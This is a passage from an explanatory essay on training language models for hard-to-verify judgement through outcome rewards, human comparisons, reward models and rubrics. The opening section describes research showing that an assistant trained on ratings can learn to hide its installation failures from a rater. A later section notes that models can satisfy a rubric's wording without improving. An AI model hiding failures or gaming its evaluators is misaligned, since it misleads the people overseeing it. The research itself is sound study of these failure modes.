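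The main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same record. Under this assumption, a policy that gets the best ratings but isn't truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't get the best ratings. Both terms are defined by what the policy does to the rater's estimates, so the theorem does not require the system to intend to deceive.

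One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log then contains no message about the installation, the rater can't tell whether the assistant tried and failed or never tried. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points, no attempt 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to fix. Suppose also that half of all attempts succeed and that every success appears in the log.

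An assistant that leaves errors visible averages 2.5 points, and one that hides them averages 2. But if the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that a silent log conceals a failure, the rater values a silent log at −0.6, and the assistant that hides errors gets an average rating of 4.7. The honest assistant still gets 2.5, so training teaches the system to hide its failures. The honest assistant would get the better rating only if the rater put the chance of a concealed failure above 83%.

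More comparisons would not help, since this rater would make the same mistake each time. Lang and colleagues therefore ask whether training could account for what the rater cannot see. They prove that some differences in value can remain undetectable even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs. In the software example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The rater's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases, so they can't show that the rater would prefer one to the other.

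In other situations, the comparisons do contain enough information. Lang and colleagues simulated four small cases in which ordinary training chose the wrong behaviour. Accounting for the rater's beliefs corrected three of them, though the researchers attribute one of those corrections to luck. The simulation supplied the rater's exact beliefs, which nobody could do for a real reviewer. Letting raters inspect some cases fully may be more practical, though it would cost more. A funder, for example, could visit a few laboratories instead of relying entirely on reports.

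### How little one late score says

Suppose the funder's record is unbiased and complete, and the funder learns three years later whether each project succeeded. The scores are then accurate, but they provide very little feedback to learn from. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made this complaint in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, calling reinforcement learning "sucking supervision through a straw". He objected that when a long solution reaches the correct answer after several wrong turns, training reinforces the wrong turns too. He said a person would instead review the work and decide which parts were good.

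Information theory puts a limit on what the straw can carry. If the model succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides on average at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. Patel's essay *bits per sample* uses this formula to compare reinforcement learning with learning from text. The maximum is one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, an attempt provides about 0.08 bits on average, because failure is hardly news. When a model learns from text, by contrast, it sees the correct next word each time, and a surprising word tells it a great deal.

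Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) derives a similar limit from the policy gradient. Each update multiplies a direction by a single number, the advantage. The direction depends only on the answer and the current model, so the reward enters only through the advantage, and an update can't contain more information about the reward than that number does. In one experiment, the company trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. In the experiments, training a small add-on of about three million parameters worked as well as adjusting all eight billion parameters of the model, which fits this estimate.

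The limit looks more severe when the attempts are long. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model learning from text gains about three bits per token (a word or part of a word). A reasoning task may take more than 10,000 tokens to produce one bit, and the longest tasks perhaps a million. The funder's 300 decisions a year provide at most 300 bits, which is fewer than 40 characters of ordinary text.

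Patel points out that a founder whose company fails after ten years has learned a lot, but very little of it from the failure itself. She learned by noticing customers' reactions and seeing particular plans go wrong along the way. The limit on what a reward can teach seems to be a strong case against learning tacit judgement from outcomes, but Thinking Machines says it applies to policy gradients and perhaps not to all reinforcement learning, since a system that also learned to predict its observations could gain more from each attempt.

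But counting bits can exaggerate the problem, because some bits are more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, points out that reinforcement learning often improves language models noticeably within ten training steps. It explains that most of the information in ordinary text is irrelevant to the task, while a reward concerns exactly what the trainer wants. Karpathy concedes that reinforcement learning improves on imitating people, since a model can find solutions that nobody has shown it.

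Repetition can also correct for the wrong turns in successful attempts. A pointless detour will appear in failed attempts too, so its positive and negative advantages largely cancel over many attempts, while a helpful habit will keep appearing more often in the successes. In a small demonstration in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021), a program moved around a grid for 30 steps and received a single reward of 1 if it spent the last three at or next to a goal, and 0 otherwise. With 30 attempts per update, it learned to reach the goal without receiving a score for any individual move.

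The smaller a habit's effect, the more decisions it takes to detect. Suppose that checking for independent replications raises a reviewer's success rate from 50% to 55%, and that she does it for half of her proposals. It would take about 1,600 decisions for the difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real effect from chance. A funder making 300 decisions a year would need more than five years. If random errors reversed 40% of the recorded outcomes, the difference would shrink to one percentage point, and detecting it would take 40,000 decisions, or about 133 years.

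Repetition works only if the reward is right on average and the model sometimes succeeds, since it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. According to the blog post, the model should also already be strong and need only a small improvement, because a few well-targeted bits of information can adjust an ability but could not teach a language from scratch. Trainers can choose tasks of suitable difficulty. Self-play does this automatically, because an opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near 50%.

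Patel's essay describes a problem that can remain even when all these conditions hold. At first, a model may rarely step back to think about what matters in an unfamiliar problem, although doing so is a general skill. Matching the problem to a familiar type is easier and often earns the same reward. Training then makes this shortcut more common, and stepping back may become too rare to appear in the sampled answers. To reward stepping back, the trainer would need problems on which the shortcut fails and the model still sometimes stops to think.

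## Learning from people's comparisons

A reviewer who cannot explain why she prefers one proposal to another can still choose between them. Trainers can collect many such choices, fit a reward model to them, and train a policy on the reward model's scores. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train language models on qualities that no program can check.

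### From choices to scores

Comparisons suit tacit judgement because the judge only has to choose the better of two items, without listing her criteria or keeping a steady sense of what separates a 6 from a 7. People also make many comparisons in their ordinary work, as when an editor accepts one story and rejects another. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) gathers 317 million such judgements on 2.8 million texts. It counts a field as creative if experts decide what is valuable, so it includes mathematics and coding, where people decide who wins a prize and which code to merge. The TASTE benchmark uses comparisons between research proposals, and other researchers treat the more cited of two papers as the preferred one.

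The reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single number, r, for each text it reads. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns two of these numbers into the probability that a person will prefer A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model scores the odd-result proposal 1.2 and the dataset proposal 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that the reviewer picks the odd result is 69%. Training minimises −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice she makes. The loss is 0.37 if she picks the odd result and 1.17 if she picks the dataset. Training also adjusts the two scores more than twice as strongly if she picks the dataset, because the adjustment is proportional to the predicted probability of the option she rejected, which is 0.69 instead of 0.31.

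As in policy training, only differences between scores count. The scores also predict comparisons that nobody made. If a third proposal scores −0.1, the model predicts that the reviewer will prefer the odd result to it 79% of the time. But because every proposal has one score, the model can't represent a reviewer who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The scores also don't show whether two proposals are both excellent or both poor, unless someone has compared them with others.

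The trainer then freezes the reward model and uses its scores as the rewards in GRPO. A reward model trained on a few thousand human choices can score millions of the policy's new responses without anyone having to judge them.

How good those choices are depends partly on how much people agree. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, in 2022, its contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. At least two explanations fit this figure. One response in each pair may really be better, and each contractor may spot it 84% of the time. Or the contractors may make no mistakes but differ in taste, with 84% preferring one kind of response and 16% the other. In either case, two people chosen at random would agree about 73% of the time. Asking the same person twice would help to separate the explanations,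 since someone with firm but unusual taste would repeat her answer.

### What averaging removes

Pooling many people's choices cancels random errors, but it can also cancel differences in taste. Suppose two experienced reviewers each make 100 choices between unexplained results and large datasets.

| Choices used | Chose the odd result | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 90 of 100 | 2.20 |
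| Second reviewer | 10 of 100 | −2.20 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 0 |

Each reviewer has a strong preference, but the reward model fitted to both gives the two kinds of project the same score, as it would if the reviewers had tossed coins. Suppose both reviewers also prefer a clear experimental plan 90% of the time. The pooled model would score clear plans 2.20 higher, the same gap as for either reviewer alone. A policy trained on these scores would learn to write clear plans but not which kind of project to propose, even with more comparisons from the same two people.

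The result is different when one taste is more common. If three in four reviewers share the first reviewer's preference, the odd result wins 70% of the pooled comparisons, which gives it a score 0.85 higher than the dataset's. Training raises the average score, so the policy will move towards proposing odd results every time, even though a quarter of the reviewers would nearly always choose the dataset.

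Real voters may differ this much. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues of 115 people who had voted on chatbots' answers in an online arena. When they fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's votes, the resulting chatbot rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the pooled ranking. For 57% of voters, the correlation was near zero or negative. But when they used Elo, the rating system used in chess, the average correlation was 0.43. If each person's votes had clearly determined a ranking, the choice of method would probably have mattered less, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from having too few votes per person.

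A separate reward model for each expert may have too few comparisons to learn that expert's judgement. A busy reviewer might make only 15, and a large language model can fit those in many ways that don't predict the reviewer's next choice.

### Fitting one researcher's taste

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to learn from exactly that many. They reduced what has to be learned about each person by assuming that researchers can share an assessment of a proposal and still value it differently. A language model first scores every proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores are the same for everyone. What varies is the preference function

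U = w · x + Σ αᵣφᵣ

where x is the difference between two proposals' scores on the criteria and w holds the weight a person gives to each criterion. The second term adds conditional rules, which apply to some proposals and not others. The person should prefer the first proposal if U is positive.

Suppose the odd result scores one point higher than the dataset on novelty and one point lower on generality. A reviewer who gives novelty a weight of 2 and generality a weight of 1 gets U = 2 − 1 = 1 and chooses the odd result. A reviewer with the weights reversed gets −1 and chooses the dataset. They agree on both proposals' scores, and each keeps her own preference, whereas averaging their choices would have produced indifference. A rule could describe a reviewer who values novelty only when existing equipment could test the idea.

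The weights start from a population prior, an estimate of what researchers in general prefer. To build it and to improve the scoring on the criteria, Fan and colleagues used a privileged teacher, a model given information about what happened after a proposal was written. A student model judges proposals without that information. When its judgements differ from reference answers, the teacher uses the later evidence to revise the student's written instructions. For instance, if the student gave high marks for novelty based on unsupported claims, the teacher might tighten the standard of evidence. The system discards a revision that leaks later information or fails to improve results on other proposals. Language models wrote the reference answers, so the prior reflects the models' judgements in hindsight rather than a survey of scientists.

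Each researcher's comparisons then adjust the weights and can add personal rules. The system keeps a personal rule only if it improves predictions on comparisons temporarily left out of the fit. The method consists of a small fitted formula and a set of instructions around a frozen language model. It is not reinforcement learning, because no reward changes a policy.

Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 comparisons for fitting and 10 for testing. Fan and colleagues measured order-consistent accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is right in both presentation orders, and gave more weight to choices the researcher was sure of. Their method scored 69.3%, compared with 64.2% for the best competing method and 47.9% for putting the 15 comparisons into a language model's prompt. The measure explains part of the gap between their method and prompting. A prompted model that guesses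 separately in each order scores 25%, but a formula that scores each proposal separately gives the same answer in both orders, so its chance level is 50%.

Learning from each person's comparisons added little. The population prior alone scored 68.0%, and adjusting the weights and rules raised this by 1.3 points, or roughly one of the 70 test pairs. With a random prior and no revisions from the teacher, the method reached 67.0% after the 15 comparisons. With so few test pairs, these three results are indistinguishable. A second run, with a smaller language model, gives better evidence of personal learning, because the score rose from 53.8% with no comparisons to 61.3% with all 15. When two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, the full method also recovered more of those conflicts than changing the weights alone did.

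The same study tried the system on 20 researchers from several fields who were browsing for ideas. When the system's ranking differed from a prompted model's, the researchers engaged more with the system's suggestion in 68% of the cases that were not ties.

### Training a policy for one researcher

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did use reinforcement learning, and they asked far more of each person. They took 400 real requests for research ideas and had five language models each write one idea per request. Two PhD students rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2, and three language models, called "LLM researchers" in the paper, rated them too.

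For each of the five, they trained a separate reward model with 27 billion parameters. Each model learned from all five ideas for a request at once. They converted the ratings into target probabilities proportional to e^rating, so ratings of 2, 0, 0, −1 and −2 become about 75%, 10%, 10%, 4% and 1%. With only two ideas, the model's predicted probabilities would follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Another term in the loss kept the model's scores close to the ratings themselves.

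They then trained a smaller model with GRPO to write ideas that the frozen reward model scored highly. Before scoring, another model rewrote each idea in neutral language, so that persuasive wording would not earn reward. A judge also deducted points for weaknesses such as unsupported claims or impractical plans. The final reward was the taste score minus these deductions and penalties for length and format.

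The students' ratings make it possible to check how personal the learned taste was. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each kind of reward model ranked in the same order as the student, on requests not used to train it.

| Ratings to predict | Student's own reward model | Other student's | Best one trained on an LLM's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD student 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 67.1% |
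| PhD student 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 62.0% |

Most of what the reward models learned from one student's ratings also applied to the other student. Training on a student's own ratings instead of the other student's added two points in one case and five in the other. The reward models trained on language models' ratings did much worse, but they were also given a literature review that the models trained on students' ratings were not, so the source of the ratings may not explain the whole gap.

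In the final test, each student compared ideas from their own trained policy with ideas from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in April 2025, without knowing which was which. One student preferred the trained policy in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. Chance alone would produce a combined result at least as good as this 36 of 60 about 8% of the time. The result is encouraging for such a small model, but it doesn't show that the policy had learned either student's personal taste, since a policy that wrote generally better ideas would also win. To test for personal taste, each student would have to compare their own policy with the other student's. Gu and colleagues ran this test only on the language models, which chose their own policies in 63% to 97% of comparisons.

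They also trained versions with parts of the reward removed and had one of the language models compare them with the full version. It chose the full version over the one without the taste score in 51 of 76 pairs, and over the one without the quality judge in 69 of 76. General quality checks seem to have contributed more than individual taste, at least according to that model's comparisons.

### Small judgements at an investment firm

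An organisation can avoid some of the averaging problem by training on the judgements of experts who share a purpose. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, did this at the hedge fund Bridgewater, in collaboration with Thinking Machines. Their experts labelled single documents instead of making comparisons, but still only had to give a verdict.

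The model had six tasks. In three, it decided whether a news article was relevant to a senior investor, whether a central bank document indicated where interest rates were going, and whether a research document helped to answer an investor's question. In two more, it identified where the boilerplate began in a document or an email. In the last, it decided whether a document contained analysis specific to that issue and, if so, where the analysis ended. Investors found the tasks trivial but struggled to explain their decisions. For example, an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland was irrelevant to US markets, while one about his threat of new tariffs on China was relevant.

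Bridgewater began with labels from outside contractors, but many of the labels were wrong. To save its experts' time, it trained a model on those labels, tested the model on the same documents, and had experts recheck only the cases where the model and the contractor disagreed. This finds scattered mistakes. But if contractors had made the same mistake consistently, the model could have learned it and agreed with them, and the experts would never have seen those cases.

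The corrected labels could serve as an answer key, which makes the reward verifiable. Bridgewater trained Qwen3-235B, an open model, first with standard GRPO and then with three changes. Giving each task its own batch in turn improved accuracy by 12.1% over mixing the tasks. Changing the limit on the size of updates improved accuracy by 10.1%. The third change penalised the model for drifting from a teacher, an earlier copy of itself. Every 20 steps, the current model became the new teacher if it had reached a new best accuracy, which improved accuracy by 3.1% over keeping the original model as teacher.

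| | Average accuracy on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| Five frontier models, plain prompt | 45.6–50.1% |
| The same models, prompt written by experts | 74.3–78.2% |
| Trained model | 84.7% |

The trained model made about 30% fewer mistakes than GPT 5.5, the best frontier model, and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. It also scored above 80%, the level at which the firm's investors said they would trust a system in daily work. But the investors' written instructions had already raised GPT 5.5 from 48.5% to 78.2%, so they had put most of what the models lacked into words, even though they found their decisions hard to explain. Training added another 6.5 points, which may reflect tacit judgement or may include conventions about boilerplate that nobody had thought to write down.

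Thinking Machines published the study on its own site and sells Tinker, the service Bridgewater used to train the model. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that the comparison is not independent and that both companies have an interest in selling their product. The newest frontier model in the test, Opus 4.8, dates from May 2026. The accuracy figures measure agreement with Bridgewater's investors, and the study does not report whether following the model's selections led to better investments.

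### Scores with and without reasons

A reward model can output a score directly, or it can write an assessment before giving a verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a choice alone doesn't show which qualities decided it, so a score-only model can learn to reward superficial ones. But a judge with tacit knowledge may decide well and explain badly, and a reward model made to explain its verdicts might have the same trouble. Two creative writing benchmarks give opposite results on whether writing an assessment first helps.

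Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, paired stories that people had posted on Reddit in answer to the same prompt and treated the one with more upvotes as preferred. They required the preferred story to be the more recent one, so that extra time to collect votes could not explain its lead, and they balanced the pairs for length. They trained several reward models on 43,827 pairs and tested them on 2,480 others. The best model that gave only a score chose the preferred story 78% of the time. A model that named the winner without explanation also reached 78%, but one that reasoned first reached 72%.

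*Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance Seed and the research community M-A-P, introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. Language models wrote the texts, a filter removed those with obvious errors, and trained annotators rated the rest for creativity, style and emotional effect. Four reward models that output only a score picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, little better than guessing. The paper reports 81.8% for reward models that reason before judging.

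| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | Reddit upvotes | Trained annotators with a written scale |
| Reward models tested | Trained on the benchmark's own pairs | Existing models, trained on other data |
| Score only | 78% (best) | 52.7% (average of four) |
| Reasoning first | 72% | 64.6% (average of three), 81.8% (best, in English) |

The 81.8% is a single model's result in English. The three reasoning models average about 65% across both languages. The reasoning and score-only models also differ in much besides reasoning. One score-only model, for example, was built to grade mathematics. Two reasoning models of the same size scored 56.8% and 81.8% in English, a wider gap than the one between the reasoning and score-only averages. Two score-only models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which may be a copying error.

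LitBench is the better test of whether reasoning helps, since its reasoning and score-only reward models learned from the same pairs. But it trained models to reason in only one way, by imitating explanations written by GPT-4.1, which may not match the reasons Reddit users voted as they did. Reinforcement learning can instead reward a model for reasoning that ends in the right verdict. Reasoning also reduced accuracy less in larger models, which reached 74%. *UniCreative* (2026) later reported 80.7% on LitBench for a model that first writes criteria suited to the prompt, slightly above the score-only models, so reasoning doesn't have to reduce accuracy on these stories.

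The source of the preferences may also affect how much reasoning helps. The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench had eight hours of training on a written scale, and a model that reasons in words may be able to reconstruct such a scale. Upvotes, by contrast, come from thousands of readers who never agreed on any criteria. If so, reasoning should help more when a judgement is easier to put into words, and least with the tacit part. Nobody has tested this directly by collecting both kinds of label for the same texts.

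Other results suggest that reasoning alone doesn't make a model a better judge. On WritingPreferenceBench, general-purpose language models that reason at length did no better as judges than those that don't. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a score of 44.7% on the same benchmark for RRM-7B, another reward model that reasons first. *Think Twice* (2025) found that, on general benchmarks, models that write a critique before scoring did not consistently beat models that only give a score.

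One weakness of training a model to reason its way to a verdict is that there are only two verdicts. A mathematics problem rarely yields to a guess, but a worthless critique picks the better of two stories half the time, and training then reinforces the critique. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, addressed this with critiques written by people, which they had for 12,000 of their 60,000 pairs. From these, a second model learned to list the points that a good critique should cover. A wrong verdict earns 0 and a right one earns 1 plus a bonus proportional to

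q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points the critique gets right, u the number it misses and e the number it gets wrong. A critique with two points right, one missing and one wrong has q = 0.57. The method improved results on all seven benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, including LitBench. It requires some of the judges to explain their choices, however, and comparisons were attractive because they didn't have to.

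Benchmark accuracy may not be enough to choose between the two kinds of reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained writing policies on reward models that reason and found that a reward model's accuracy on familiar kinds of data did not by itself predict how good a policy it would produce. Some partly trained reward models produced better policies than fully trained ones. A funder deciding between a score and a reasoned verdict would therefore do better to train a small policy with each and have its reviewers compare the resulting proposals without knowing which policy wrote them.

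## Turning judgement into written criteria

A reviewer can compare proposals without giving her reasons, but to write a rubric she has to state them as criteria that an LLM judge can check one at a time. The trainer can then see which criteria an answer missed, whereas a reward model gives only a single number. But if people know more than they can tell, as Polanyi put it, any written list will leave something out, and a model trained on the list may not learn it.

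### From a list of criteria to a reward

Much of the later work builds on the method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Before training, a language model reads each question and a reference answer, then writes a rubric for that question, with 7.5 criteria on average. Each criterion has to make sense on its own so that a judge without specialist knowledge can check it. The model labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake to avoid.

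One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends giving only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric lists using the right formula and recommending about 150 as essential criteria, and explaining why the first dose should be partial as an important one. If the reference answer had the wrong dose, the rubric would probably have it too, and training would reward the mistake.

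During training, an LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. An answer earns the credit for a pitfall by avoiding the mistake.

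Suppose a model in training writes a proposal to investigate the odd result, and the funder has a five-item rubric for it.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Met? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a test that would separate a real effect from an equipment fault | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Includes a reason why current theory doesn't predict the result | Essential | 1.0 | No | 0 |
| Includes a plan in case the result doesn't replicate | Important | 0.7 | Yes | 0.7 |
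| Includes a cost comparison with another approach | Optional | 0.3 | No | 0 |
| Avoids treating the effect as established | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 |
| Total | | 3.9 | | 2.6 |

The reward is 2.6 / 3.9, or 0.67. The judge grades the model's other proposals the same way, and GRPO compares the rewards. If a rubric has only one criterion that a program can check, the formula gives the verifiable reward used for mathematics.

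A weighted sum assumes that each criterion contributes independently to the total, as *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out. In real judgement, criteria often depend on one another. A proposal that missed only the first criterion would score 2.9 / 3.9, or 0.74, which is higher than the proposal in the table. But without a test that can detect an equipment fault, the project could not reach any conclusion.

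Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric, including the labels, and give the answer one overall rating from 1 to 10, rescaled to between 0 and 1, instead of summing scores for the criteria. A judge could then give the untestable proposal a 2, whatever else it got right. This version did best overall, although its scores are harder to trace to particular criteria. Deciding how much a weakness matters is part of a reviewer's judgement, and here leaving that decision to the judge worked better than fixing it in advance.

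### What the rubrics improved

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions or about 20,000 science questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The main baseline was direct Likert scoring, in which the same judge rates an answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method beat this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20% to about 26%.

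The baseline judge was at a disadvantage because the rubrics contained information from reference answers that it was not given. When the judge could compare each answer with the reference, the rubrics had a small but consistent advantage. A smaller experiment, which trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, helps separate the effect of using rubrics from the effect of having the reference information.

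| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone raised the score by about 8 points, and the two together raised it by 12. Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct.

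The weights mattered less than the range of criteria. In another set of runs, keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, but removing the labels raised it to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that this is because models are poor at anticipating the mistakes that matter, which often takes human intuition. Awkward wording may also have contributed. The bicarbonate rubric's pitfall reads "Does not mention the risks", so a judge that took it literally would give credit to an answer that left them out.

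Neither benchmark can show whether the model acquired any tacit judgement. HealthBench grades answers against criteria that doctors wrote down, so a quality that none of them wrote down can't affect the score. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in training and also graded the final HealthBench answers. GPQA-Diamond is more independent, but its questions have known answers.

### Expert grades and hidden evidence

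Experts can also supply the criteria by grading a few examples and explaining their grades. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tried this at the investment company Vanguard with an agent that rewrites a user's question as a search query. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2, based on whether the search then found documents that answered the question. The researchers turned the experts' explanations into four criteria and checked the judge's scores against grades they had held back.

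The judge marks each criterion 0, 1 or 2. Each mark is halved and multiplied by the criterion's weight: 0.35 for preserving the user's meaning, 0.25 for keeping key names and dates, 0.25 for adding specific terms, and 0.15 for clean wording. A rewrite with marks of 2, 1, 1 and 2 scores 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75. The final reward combines this score with an automatic measure of how highly the search ranked passages containing the known answer.

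They wanted a "dense" reward, one with many possible values, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of equal rewards. If each rewrite has probability p of passing a pass-or-fail test, all G rewrites in a group get the same result with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If each rewrite of a hard question has a 10% chance of passing, all eight rewrites in a group will get the same reward about 43% of the time. In practice this happened more often, and only 6.5% of groups had unequal rewards under the pass-or-fail test. The blended reward raised that share to about 44%, but the graded search measure alone reached 41.4%, so the rubric contributed little to the increase.

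The rubric did make the rewards more useful. The table shows how often the search put an answer in its top three results.

| Query used | Answer in the top three |
|---|---|
| User's original question | 71.9% |
| Rewrite after pass-or-fail training | 68.0% |
| Rewrite after training on the graded search measure | 71.9% |
| Rewrite after training on the search measure and rubric | 73.6–74.0% |

Training with the rubric was therefore about two points better than leaving the question alone. This is weak evidence about tacit judgement because the test used public factual questions with known answers, and the reward relied on those answers. Bansal and colleagues also didn't compare their rubric with one written without experts, so any sensible rubric might have produced the same gain.

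A judge can also mark more reliably if it sees evidence that the model lacks. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper, derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The model sees only the question, while the judge also sees the answer, the rubric and the passage the rubric came from, so it can check technical claims against the source instead of relying on its own memory. A longer version of the paper, *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), suggests giving the judge patients' charts in the same way for clinical reasoning.

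After training, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model earned 71.7% of the available marks on rubrics it had not trained on. It also improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks that did not come from the documents. These improvements are better evidence than the rubric score because they don't depend on the judge's opinion. A funder's judge could similarly read a project's final report while the model saw only the proposal, though some criteria might then reward lucky guesses. But a source passage mainly helps the judge check facts, and doesn't help much with deciding whether a question was worth asking.

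### When judging is easier than writing

Many readers can recognise a good story but couldn't write one. If the same is true of language models, a model could improve by grading its own work. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define a model as having this "generation-verification gap" if, for some N, the answer it picks as the best of N attempts is better on average than a single answer.

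They had Qwen3 models compare their own stories in pairs and choose an overall winner, with GPT-5.2 as the outside judge. The chosen stories were better than single attempts even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with more attempts and was larger for the eight-billion-parameter model than for the four-billion-parameter one.

This definition is weaker than the claim that grading is easier than producing. Suppose half of a model's stories are good and half are bad, and the model picks the better of two unequal stories 55% of the time. Choosing between two stories raises the share of good ones from 50% to 52.5%, so the gap exists even though the model judges barely better than a coin toss. Weak judgement can still be useful for training if its errors are random, as the earlier arithmetic on noisy labels showed.

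To train on the gap, Motwani and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. For each prompt, the policy writes eight stories, and the judge compares every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's reward on a criterion is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. With three criteria, a story that won six comparisons on the newest and four and two on the others would get

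½ × 6/7 + ¼ × 4/7 + ¼ × 2/7 = 0.64

Comparisons can distinguish between stories even when all eight are poor or all eight are good. But eight stories make 28 pairs, so comparing every pair on 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons for each prompt. The average reward also stays at one half however much the stories improve, because every win for one story is a loss for another. To see progress, the trainer has to compare the policy's stories with something outside the group.

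GPT-5.2 compared stories from several trained versions of the four-billion-parameter model with stories from the original.

| Training method | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| Whole rubric, scored answer by answer | 57.5% |
| Criteria added gradually, scored answer by answer | 55.7% |
| Whole rubric, compared in pairs | 69.6% |
| Criteria added gradually, compared in pairs | 73.9% |

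Most of the improvement came from comparing stories in pairs. Three further runs that added the criteria in random orders had win rates between 73.9% and 81.0%, so the gradual schedule probably helped as well. On HealthBench, however, adding criteria gradually gave most of the gain even without comparisons. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the criteria. A judge can check whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects without comparing it with another answer, but it is harder to score a plot's clarity.

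Three professional annotators also preferred the trained model's stories. They each compared 500 pairs and chose the trained model's story over the original model's 70.5% of the time. Because they judged the stories overall, this is better evidence of improvement than a rubric score. However, they did not compare the method with ordinary rubric training.

### What a written list misses

A rubric can contain only the part of a tacit judgement that someone manages to put into words. Training on the rubric would then improve that part and neglect the rest, or damage the rest where the two conflict. Motwani and colleagues saw something like this when they trained models for 200 steps on a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Adding more criteria reduces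 the problem, but only for qualities that somebody has named. A model can also learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without writing any better.

Rubrics can even make a judge worse. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested this at Meta by having GPT-4o choose the better of two answers. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and a second benchmark containing about 10,200 choices that people made between chatbots' answers.

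| GPT-4o's instructions | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Accuracy on people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Rubric written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined rubric | 73.3% | 73.7% |

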